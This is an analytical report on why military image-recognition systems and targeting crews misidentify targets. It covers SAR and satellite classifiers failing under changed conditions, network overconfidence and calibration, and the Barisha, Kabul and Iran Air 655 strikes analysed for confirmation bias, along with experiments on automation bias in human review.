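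Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much the standard MSTAR score depends on the vehicles. He blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. It named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Researchers had warned since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, which a program can learn in place of the vehicle. A network could also get 98.5 percent from the vehicle with most of the ground blanked out, so the standard score does not show whether a network has learned to use the vehicle or the ground.

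A newer dataset makes it possible to test this under changed conditions. Liu, Li and colleagues (*ATRNet-STAR*, 2025) flew a drone carrying radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandy ground and bare soil, at four depression angles (the angle at which the radar looks down). They report 194,324 images, although Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. They compared ten classification methods. The table shows the best result in each test and the result for SARATR-X, a network that was pre-trained on radar images and did best when training and test conditions matched.

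| What differed between training and test | Best of ten methods | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene (trained on open ground, tested among buildings and trees) | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 26.4% |

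Changing the frequency band did little harm, but changing the scene or viewpoint did severe harm. A buyer who chose a method by its score when test conditions matched training could choose badly, because the method that did best on unfamiliar sides of the vehicles had the lowest such score of the ten, 76.4 percent.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary test scores can help predict accuracy under new conditions. *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 study of many models and datasets, found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. The results for ten methods on ATRNet-STAR only partly fit that finding. Accuracy when test conditions match training has a correlation of about 0.8 with accuracy at new depression angles, but close to zero with accuracy in new scenes. Even a perfect correlation would only rank the methods correctly, and the best of them could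 still fail.

Shaya used the same images to study why recognition is so much less accurate in new scenes. His network correctly identified 96.8 percent of fresh images from the scenes it had trained on, but only 22.8 percent of images from new ones. When he trained and tested it with most of the background removed, its accuracy in new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. The background had therefore been misleading the network, as Liu and colleagues had suspected. But this version was still 64 points less accurate in new scenes than in old ones, so background is only a small part of the explanation. Buildings and trees also hide parts of a vehicle and add echoes, and the square Shaya left visible was big enough to include some of those echoes.

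Pre-training on radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, which was pre-trained this way, scored 16.8 percent in new scenes and relied on the background more than Shaya's main network, which had been pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Viewing angle mattered about as much as scene. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images near the test angle.

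These figures overstate the military danger in some respects. The networks had to tell apart 40 models of civilian vehicle, and confusing two makes of van would rarely matter to a targeting officer, but confusing a van with a launcher would. An armed force would also try to collect images from cluttered places before fighting in them. However, none of the vehicles in the test had a crew trying to hide it.

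### Buildings from above

Recognising what a building is used for is often harder than recognising a vehicle, because schools, offices and barracks can look alike. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes one based on satellite photographs called the Functional Map of the World (FMoW). A network must classify each image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall, a road bridge or an educational institution. The main score is the network's accuracy in the worst of five world regions, so a good result in Europe can't make up for a bad one elsewhere.

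*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes one test set of 11,327 images from 2002 to 2013, the same period as the training data, and another of 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy was generally lowest in Africa, which has fewer training images than any region except Oceania. A network with respectable average accuracy worldwide may therefore do worst where few labelled images exist.

Grouping images by continent may still be too coarse, because there are large differences within continents. *OT on the Map* (2026) therefore divides the same data by country and keeps the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. This is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves out the countries with the least data, where a shift is likely to do the most harm. Results for newer networks can also be hard to compare with those from the original benchmark. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025),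 which tests several versions of the image model CLIP, describes the shifted set as 17 countries withheld from training, whereas the original benchmark withholds later years. Recognising schools in an unfamiliar country is a different task from recognising newer schools in a familiar one, so a score on one task is little guide to performance on the other.

The changes to Maven after the Minab strike include help in judging whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. If that help comes from image recognition, its accuracy in Iran depends on how closely Iranian schools resemble those in the training data.

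### Why a network can be confident about something unfamiliar

A typical classification network computes a raw score *z* for each class it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the network assigns all of the probability to the classes it was trained on, even if the image shows none of them. Suppose those classes are only launchers and lorries, and an image gets a launcher score of 6 and a lorry score of 3. The probability of a launcher is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95 percent. A piece of farm machinery that resembles neither might get −2 and −5. The difference is still 3, so the probability is still about 95 percent. The probability measures only how much better "launcher" fits than "lorry", so it can be high even when neither fits well.

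The network can even assign a higher probability to its answer for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one. The raw scores are weighted sums of features the network extracts from the image. If strong glare makes a launcher-like feature three times as intense as in any training picture, the difference between the scores might grow from 3 to 9, and the probability from 95 to 99.99 percent. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it pushes the probability of the right answer towards 1 on the training pictures and leaves the network's behaviour on other kinds of picture almost unconstrained.

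Shaya found a related effect when a network's training images had gaps. He trained it on images of 30 vehicle types at two depression angles and another 10 types at only one of them, then tested it at the angle those 10 lacked. With the angles 45 degrees apart, it recognised the 10 types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it had been trained on no images of any type at the test angle. It assigned 89.5 percent of their images to one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75 percent expected from random guessing. The network had apparently learned that any image from that angle must show one of those 30 types. It identified the 30 types correctly 68.6 percent of the time, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that training images were missing. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but he counted which type the network chose and did not report its probabilities.

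### Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images

Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With a constant of 2, the difference of 3 in the example becomes 1.5, and the probability falls from 95 to 82 percent. Developers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on labelled images they have held back. If those images come from the old conditions, the constant is fitted to those conditions. A network calibrated on Shaya's training scenes would have an average confidence of about 97 percent there. To stay calibrated in the new scenes, its average confidence would have to drop by 74 points without any separate signal that the scene had changed. It might drop somewhat, since many of the new images would be ambiguous, but the method doesn't ensure that it drops by the right amount.

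A separate check can flag an image as unlike the training data when the highest probability is low, when all the raw scores are low, when the image's features are far from those of any training picture, or when several separately trained networks disagree. The farm machinery in the example would pass a check on probability but fail one on raw scores. Networks that have all learned the same background from the same pictures may make the same mistake instead of disagreeing, as the Belgrade reviewers did.

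How well such a check works depends on the kind of shift. Snow changes the images, so a good check has a fair chance of detecting it. A fall in the number of launchers leaves each image looking normal, although someone who compares thousands of results may notice that the proportions have changed. A perfect decoy passes every check on the image because nothing about the image is unusual. To catch it, the force needs other evidence, such as heat or radio signals.

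Some shifts can be detected without examining the image. A radar operator knows the depression angle, and Shaya suggests comparing it with the nearest angle in the training images for each candidate vehicle, then sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Date, place and weather could be used in the same way. Such a check would have given a warning in Simpson's test, where the sensor and angle had changed. This leaves open how large a gap should make the system decline to identify a vehicle.

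A warning doesn't make the network better at recognising snow-covered tanks. Retraining did so in Ukraine, but it required pictures of the actual enemy in the actual conditions, which a force may not have in the first days of a war. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images, but simulated radar images differ from real ones. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists this difference among the main obstacles, along with changes of sensor, resolution and viewing angle.

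### The Barisha attack, 2019

A recognition system can also identify an object correctly without establishing whether it should be attacked. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided a compound in Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation mainly about Somalia, that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm.

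Nobody disputes that a van was on the road, but accounts differ on who was in it. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that militants from outside Islamic State had headed to the scene and that the van "displayed hostile intent". Barakat told NPR that the three men worked at an olive press, that his friends were driving him home by the shortest route, and that they did not know Baghdadi was there. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

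Maven would have detected a van full of labourers as readily as a van full of fighters. However accurately it detected vehicles, its detection was therefore no evidence of whether the van was hostile (a likelihood ratio of 1). The commander had to judge that from the van's behaviour, mainly that it kept coming. Dana Pittard, a retired general who had helped lead the war against Islamic State, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves. But in Michigan Public (2020) he also called the actions of the men in the van understandable, since a driver who sees a shot in the dark may not know where it came from and may accelerate. If innocent drivers often do this, an approaching van is weak evidence of an attack.

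The detection was still useful to the troops, who would have wanted to know about the van if it had been carrying attackers. It also meant someone had to decide quickly about a vehicle that might otherwise have passed unnoticed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US on reducing civilian casualties, told Michigan Public (2023) that Barisha appeared to be one of many cases over 20 years in which US forces killed civilians they had mistaken for a threat. Most of that period came before Maven. Better detection will not prevent such deaths unless the force also has a way to find out who is in a vehicle and enough time to use it.

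## Confirmation bias: the Kabul drone strike and Iran Air Flight 655

The troops at Barisha had little time to judge an approaching van, but in Kabul two years later, an American strike team watched a car for eight hours and still mistook an aid worker for a bomber. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes, was largely responsible. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a related error within minutes. They shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving at them, although their own radar data showed it climbing.

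### The Kabul strike, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people. In the following days intelligence agencies warned of further attacks. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes a strike cell in Qatar assigned to disrupt such plots. The cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 reports in the 36 hours before the US drone strike. One of the most frequent details was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

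General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, gave a timeline in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). As many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that, according to intelligence, planners from Islamic State's Afghan branch were using. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid organisation.

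The drones followed the car. The driver picked up another man with a bag at 9:05 a.m., and at 9:35 the car reached the aid organisation's office, where all three men went inside. At 11:19 they unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time the strike cell learned of intelligence that an Islamic State leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. The men were at another office building from 12:11 to 1:27 p.m. and back at the aid office by 2:00. Men there then loaded the boot with what the strike cell took to be explosives. Khan, Aikins and colleagues (2021) established that the objects were canisters of water that Ahmadi was taking home to his family.

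The car left at 3:47 with four men in it. Ahmadi dropped off his passengers one at a time, the last at 4:39. At 4:51 he backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come to it all day. Another man walked up to the car, and the strike cell judged him an accomplice. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit the car.

The Kabul drone strike killed three men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and five other children, the youngest of whom was two. Investigators who reviewed the video saw a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, whom nobody in the strike cell had noticed. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, told Stars and Stripes and other media that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have had to be looking for one.

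The explosion seemed to confirm the theory because it was larger than a Hellfire missile normally produces, and the cell reported that explosives in the car had gone off. Later analysis found that the most probable cause of the larger blast was a propane tank behind the car.

### One bad strike or a bad method

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, found no violation of law, including the law of war. It attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said thought the team's conclusions were wrong but "not unreasonable" given the information they had. He mentioned other, classified similarities between Ahmadi's car and the one in the warnings, which nobody ever found.

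Part of Central Command's investigation became public in January 2023, when *The New York Times* obtained 66 redacted pages through a lawsuit. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes analysts who were already on edge when they saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) notes that many of the sworn statements record concern about civilian casualties after the strike, although officials publicly defended it for more than two weeks. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, concluded that the personnel "saw what they wanted to see".

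It is still disputed whether the compound was what the strike cell thought it was. McKenzie said it was "very definitely" linked to Islamic State, because militants fired rockets from it at the airport less than a day later. *Times* reporters found that Ahmadi had an innocent reason to stop there, and that the military still did not know where the building at the centre of the plot was. Both accounts could be partly right, since Ahmadi could have collected a bag from a place that militants also used. But if the *Times* is right about the location, the strike cell's strongest lead was wrong before the Corolla arrived.

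Said warned repeatedly against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which a team had carried out in self-defence and under great pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees, arguing that procedures refined over two decades failed at every step in one day and that nothing about them was specific to Kabul. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan and often turns up in threat reports. Ahmadi carried water because the supply at his house was unreliable. The bag matched a report about how the airport bomber had operated, but it was a laptop bag from his boss. After 20 years in Kabul, the military apparently did not know that the building he visited was the office of an American charity.

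Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) also argues that the military's analysis of intelligence has long-standing faults, and The Intercept (2021) calls the evidence behind fatal strikes "often razor thin". Neither source can show how often such errors happen, because most strikes take place where no reporter can retrace the victim's day. However, The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* found similar failures in many other cases. Central Command replied that mistakes come from incomplete information or misinterpreting it, and that it tries to learn from them.

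In his defence, McKenzie said that future strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard than "reasonable certainty" and would allow more time to study a target's habits. In the same briefing, he stressed that the Kabul strike "was not a rushed strike". Whether more time would help depends on what the extra surveillance can reveal.

### How ordinary behaviour adds up to certainty

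Bayes' rule makes the error easy to see. Suppose that a crew makes ten observations of a driver. After all ten,

posterior odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*₁₀

where each *L* is the likelihood ratio of one observation, given the others. If civilians and bombers are equally likely to carry jugs, visit offices and pick up colleagues, every *L* is 1 and so is the product. Ten such observations should leave the odds exactly where they were.

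Now suppose that the crew treats each observation as mildly suspicious, with an *L* of 2. The odds grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A crew that began by putting the chance that the driver was a bomber at 0.1 percent now puts it at 51 percent. If it began at 10 percent, it ends above 99 percent. A reviewer who asked about any single step would hear a sensible answer, which fits Said's remark that none of the people he questioned gave him an illogical one.

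The jugs show how a crew can make this mistake. It is reasonable to let a belief about the driver influence a guess about his cargo. If there is a 60 percent chance that he is a bomber, and a bomber's jugs would hold explosives while an aid worker's would hold water, there is a 60 percent chance that these hold explosives. The error comes when somebody writes down "loading explosives" and then counts it as a new reason to think he is a bomber, even though the guess was based on that belief.

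Suppose two crews watch the same footage, one initially 60 percent sure that the driver is a bomber and the other 60 percent sure that he is an aid worker. The first crew reads all ten observations as suspicious, and the second reads them all as innocent. Each multiplies the odds of its initial belief by 1,024 and ends more than 99.9 percent sure of it. If the observations are in fact neutral, each crew should still be 60 percent sure.

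Extra time makes this worse. After 20 neutral observations that a crew reads in the same way, the factor is more than a million. Extra time helps if the crew spends it looking for things that a bomber and an aid worker would do differently. A stricter standard of proof, such as the "near certainty" required for many other US strikes, doesn't help much, because the crew's inflated confidence will meet it.

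A white Corolla at a suspect compound in Kabul was evidence of a plot, though weaker than it looked. Suppose one car in ten in the city is a white Corolla and ten cars visit the compound in a morning. Even without a plot, the chance that at least one is a white Corolla is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If a plot would make such a visit certain, seeing one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Other observations were probably evidence against a plot. The driver let colleagues out one by one at the end of the afternoon, which looks more like a journey home from work than the approach to an attack.

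### Sixty reports and one car

The number of warnings also made the case look stronger. But agreement among reports adds little evidence if they share a source, as with the Belgrade reviewers. Five reports of a white Corolla, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 243 if they are independent, but only by 3 if they all came from one intercepted conversation. McKenzie said that most of the 60 reports came from signals intelligence and some from human sources. The number of separate sources is not public.

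A long list of reports also produces matches by chance. Suppose each of the 60 reports has a 5 percent chance of fitting something an innocent driver does in a day. On average three will fit, and the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. The report of a cell leader dropping off supplies just as Ahmadi's passengers unloaded jugs is the kind of match to expect, particularly since people all over Kabul were presumably unloading things at 11:20 in the morning. McKenzie said the military tracked many others that day but lacked the resources to track them as closely as Ahmadi. If a report described a common activity, the military was therefore most likely to match it to his car.

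McKenzie also acknowledged that some of the intelligence conflicted with the drone footage. A fair assessment would have weighed those reports against the ones that matched. Once the team had settled on Ahmadi, it also began to suspect people near him. His cousin, who had once worked as a contractor for the US military, became a suspect by walking up to the car.

### The shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655

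On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it, killing all 290 people on board. The main source is the US Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988), which was based partly on the ship's data tapes.

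The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The crew had intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. During the airliner's flight, one of the cruiser's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell across the darkened control room. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

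An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. It was misidentified as an F-14 because of a stray signal. Military aircraft could answer identification queries in Mode II, while airliners used Mode III. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his console as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. But he had to adjust the range of the device that received replies by hand, and it stayed set to Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. The reply was Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

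### What the Aegis system displayed

The Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers and several kinds of display. They did not all show the same things.

| Display | What it showed about Flight 655 |
|---|---|
| Read-out on each operator's console | Course, speed, a steadily rising altitude, and a civilian Mode III reply, code 6760 |
| Separate indicator for identification replies | One Mode II reply, code 1100, early in the flight and never again |
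| Large screens in front of the captain | A symbol with its course and speed, and the tag "F-14", which an operator had typed in; no live altitude |

Later accounts have exaggerated both the crew's error and the system's. Snopes writes that no console showed a Mode II signal. That is true of the track data on the tapes, but General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of Central Command, accepted that the separate indicator had received one. Time reported that in the first weeks people asked how Aegis could have mistaken an airliner for a fighter, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. People supplied the label "F-14", which the screen then displayed beside measured data.

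The large screens were partly to blame because they did not show whether the aircraft was climbing. To find out, an officer had to look down at a small read-out, remember the altitude and compare it with a later one. Rogers routinely relied on operators to read it for him. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from his computers.

### "Scenario fulfillment"

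Until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the crew gave Rogers correct altitudes. Then a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began reporting over the circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The tapes show it climbing, from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,370 at 12 miles and 12,950 at 10 miles, when the crew fired the first missile. It was at 13,500 feet when the missile struck.

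Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the tapes and the testimony differed so much. They suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. A person under stress who is convinced that a particular sequence of events is under way may reject data that don't fit and perceive data that do. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft dive. He seems, in Fogarty's words, to have unconsciously tried to "make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

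The inquiry also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out the range and others heard it as altitude, or that he may have confused the two on his read-out. This is plausible because the range fell from 15 miles to 10 as the altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. A correct series of ranges, such as "fourteen, twelve, ten", would have sounded like a dive.

Errors of memory added to the confusion. After the engagement, the ship reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet, a figure one operator said he could not get out of his mind. The airliner did descend through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Several of the crew also remembered the same wrong Mode III code, 6675 instead of 6760. Either they had each misread it the same way or, more likely, they had heard it from one another. Three other people on watch supported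 the coordinator's report of a descent, but the reviewers could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently.

The crew read other signs in the same way. The aircraft was about three miles from the centre of an air corridor 20 miles wide, which some found suspicious because earlier airliners had kept to the centreline. It gave off no radar signals typical of an F-14, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. When Rogers had a missile-guidance radar pointed at it, one of his officers thought it veered towards another American ship, though its recorded course barely changed.

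### The reused track number

Navy historian Cox (2018) gives a different account of the descent in *The Fog of War*. Each track on the network had a number, and Flight 655 began as 4474. The frigate USS Sides had given the same aircraft the number 4131, and the computers kept that one. According to Cox, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots. But 4474 now belonged to a US Navy jet preparing to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

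The released text of Fogarty's inquiry does not contain this exchange, and it concludes that the data link did not give one number to two aircraft at once. That conclusion does not necessarily contradict Cox's account, since a system can reuse a number without giving it to two aircraft at the same time. The timeline also records an operator briefly selecting track 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when the aircraft on that track was 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 never went much above 385 knots, yet the ship's report after the engagement gave its speed as 445. This fits Cox's account well but doesn't prove it.

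If Cox is right, the report of a descent was accurate but described a different aircraft. The crew's expectations would then explain why nobody questioned the report, but not where it came from.

### Whether the altitude mattered

The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the effect of the false report that the aircraft was descending. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". He blamed Rogers's air defence adviser for passing on the report without looking at the read-out directly in front of him. The adviser said he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. This was almost the opposite of automation bias, since he relied on his colleagues rather than a machine that was right.

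Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the aircraft's altitude was probably not decisive. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. An attacker at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have dived on the ship.

Their disagreement depends on how often an attacking fighter climbs. Suppose the crew rightly put the odds of an attack at 4 to 1 before considering altitude. If a steady climb is ten times as common among airliners leaving Bandar Abbas as among attackers, observing one cuts the probability of an attack from 80 percent to 29 percent. If a dive is ten times as common among attackers, a false report of one raises the probability from 80 percent to 98 percent. If a climb is only twice as common among airliners, as Crowe's argument might imply, observing one lowers the probability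 only to 67 percent, and a captain might still fire. Crowe also wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until something proved otherwise, and that the proof never came. But an airliner whose pilot is not listening to the warning frequency can do little to supply that proof except keep flying like an airliner.

The crew of the Sides saw the same aircraft and reached the right answer. Their captain, David Carlson, knew that the Vincennes had called it an F-14. His ship pointed a missile radar at it to see whether the pilot would react, as a fighter pilot with a warning receiver probably would, but the pilot did not. Carlson also saw that the aircraft was climbing and showed no sign of a fighter's radar. According to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute, he thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. It was not heading for his ship, which must have made it easier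 to think. But Carlson assumed that the newer cruiser had better information, and he kept his assessment to himself.

### Ambiguous and contradictory evidence

In Kabul, most of the video was consistent with both an aid worker and a bomber. Said told reporters that the intelligence could be read as confirming the threat or as benign. Closer study of the video would not have revealed what was in the jugs, so the team needed information from elsewhere, such as the name of the organisation in the building where Ahmadi spent much of the day. On the Vincennes, the data contradicted the crew's belief, and an officer could have discovered this by checking the read-out twice, a few seconds apart.

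The contrast between the two cases isn't perfect. The Kabul footage did contradict one belief, that no civilians were in the courtyard. Just Security cites reports that CIA analysts had noticed signs of children before the strike, but they worked elsewhere and their warning did not arrive in time. For the Vincennes crew, the pilot's silence was ambiguous. The difference still matters for prevention, because a display that makes contradictory data hard to miss would have helped the Vincennes crew but would have done little for most of what the Kabul team saw.

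### Red teams, advocates and blind second looks

After the Kabul strike, Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias, wider sharing of information during an operation and a review of how crews check for civilians. One idea was a red team, a separate group that would look for faults in the main team's conclusion and ask what else the team might be looking at. A Just Security article said it was hard to imagine why the military had not adopted such a basic measure long before.

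There is little direct evidence that red teams prevent mistaken strikes, and the public summary of Said's report cites none. The indirect evidence from the two cases is mixed.

A simpler version assigns one person to argue that the target is a civilian. On the Vincennes, an officer did this without being asked. The officer saw the aircraft slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, and the engagement continued. The objection was not enough because it did not oblige anyone to act. It might have worked if a rule had required an officer to read out the altitude twice before the captain could turn the firing key. In Kabul, an advocate could have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above, found that it matched Ahmadi's, and insisted that someone identify the building. However, people may come to treat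 an appointed objector as a formality and ignore the objections.

Withholding the label from a second analyst deals with the problem more directly. Suppose an analyst wrongly judges one innocent car in ten to be a threat, and a strike requires two analysts to agree. If the second works independently, both are wrong about the same innocent car 1 percent of the time. Now suppose the second analyst knows the first one's answer and accepts it half the time without checking. Both are then wrong 5.5 percent of the time (0.1 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1]). However, the blind check also misses more real threats. If each analyst recognises 90 percent of them, two who work independently will agree on only 81 percent, compared with 85.5 percent when the second knows the first one's answer.

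The benefit will usually be smaller than this, because both analysts watch the same video. A man loading heavy containers may look sinister to both, particularly if they know that a bomb attack is expected. A blind analyst also lacks information that is sometimes relevant, such as why the car attracted attention. To address this, the second analyst could estimate only how common each observation would be among bombers and among ordinary drivers. Someone else would then combine the ratios of those estimates with the earlier intelligence, only once. That would stop the team from interpreting the video in light of its belief and then treating that interpretation as further evidence for it.

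Carlson's experience on the Sides suggests that a second look can succeed even when the second observer knows the label. He used a test that could distinguish a fighter from an airliner, and he had less reason to be afraid. But a correct second opinion can be useless if nobody asks for it. A procedure that required a second ship to identify the aircraft independently before a launch would have made him report his conclusion, and would have taken a few seconds.

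The time available limits all of these remedies. A red team could have done a good deal in the eight hours available in Kabul, but not in the less than four minutes that Rogers had. Emergencies like his require changes made beforehand. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way for the identification device to follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would remove the cause of the false F-14 signal. He also proposed missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones fly like airliners. Crews that train only against attackers get no practice in deciding that a target is harmless. Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The display changes have the clearer rationale, because they make altitude, the decisive fact, visible to everyone,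 including a frightened crew that is not looking for it.

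## Human review of machine recommendations: what experiments show

Armed forces usually present human approval of targets as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but officers may accept a recommendation that is wrong. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error when they believed a colleague over a correct read-out. Experiments vary widely in how often reviewers caught the machine's mistakes, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the reviewers could check the answer for themselves.

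### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is checking a machine's output less than its reliability warrants. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For instance, an analyst might overlook a clinic beside a target because the software did not mark it. It can also cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, such as by approving a strike on a bakery that the software labelled an arms store. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than one's own judgement.

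To show that people are biased toward a machine's recommendations, an experiment has to measure how well they do the task on their own as well as how often they defer to the machine. Someone who can't tell two aircraft apart should rely on a program that usually can, and will sometimes be wrong as a result, so a mistake made by following the program isn't enough to show bias.

More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Suppose a program mislabels 10 percent of objects, and reviewers who know it is erratic catch 90 percent of its mistakes. One object in a hundred ends up with a wrong label. If a better program mislabels only 2 percent, but reviewers trust it and catch only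 40 percent of its mistakes, the rate rises to 1.2 in a hundred.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a few features of an aeroplane's shape to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with 10 seconds for each easier round and 7 for each harder one, in which more of the aircraft was hidden.

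After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the recommendation was right. These combinations made eight treatments. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and their first answer was final.

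People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, they switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and a worse view, so the experiment can't separate the effect of haste from that of the worse view.

How often people switched after AI advice also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but it explains very little of the variation between individuals, and few respondents were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

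The bigger difficulty is that participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given 50 percent. People with such low accuracy have good reason to take advice, so their switching shows that the advice influenced them, but not that they trusted it too much.

### The cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets switched in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the matched group.

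The researchers counted mistakes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could confirm the answer from a printed guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and members of the public in 9.0 percent. These figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of rounds and members of the public in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

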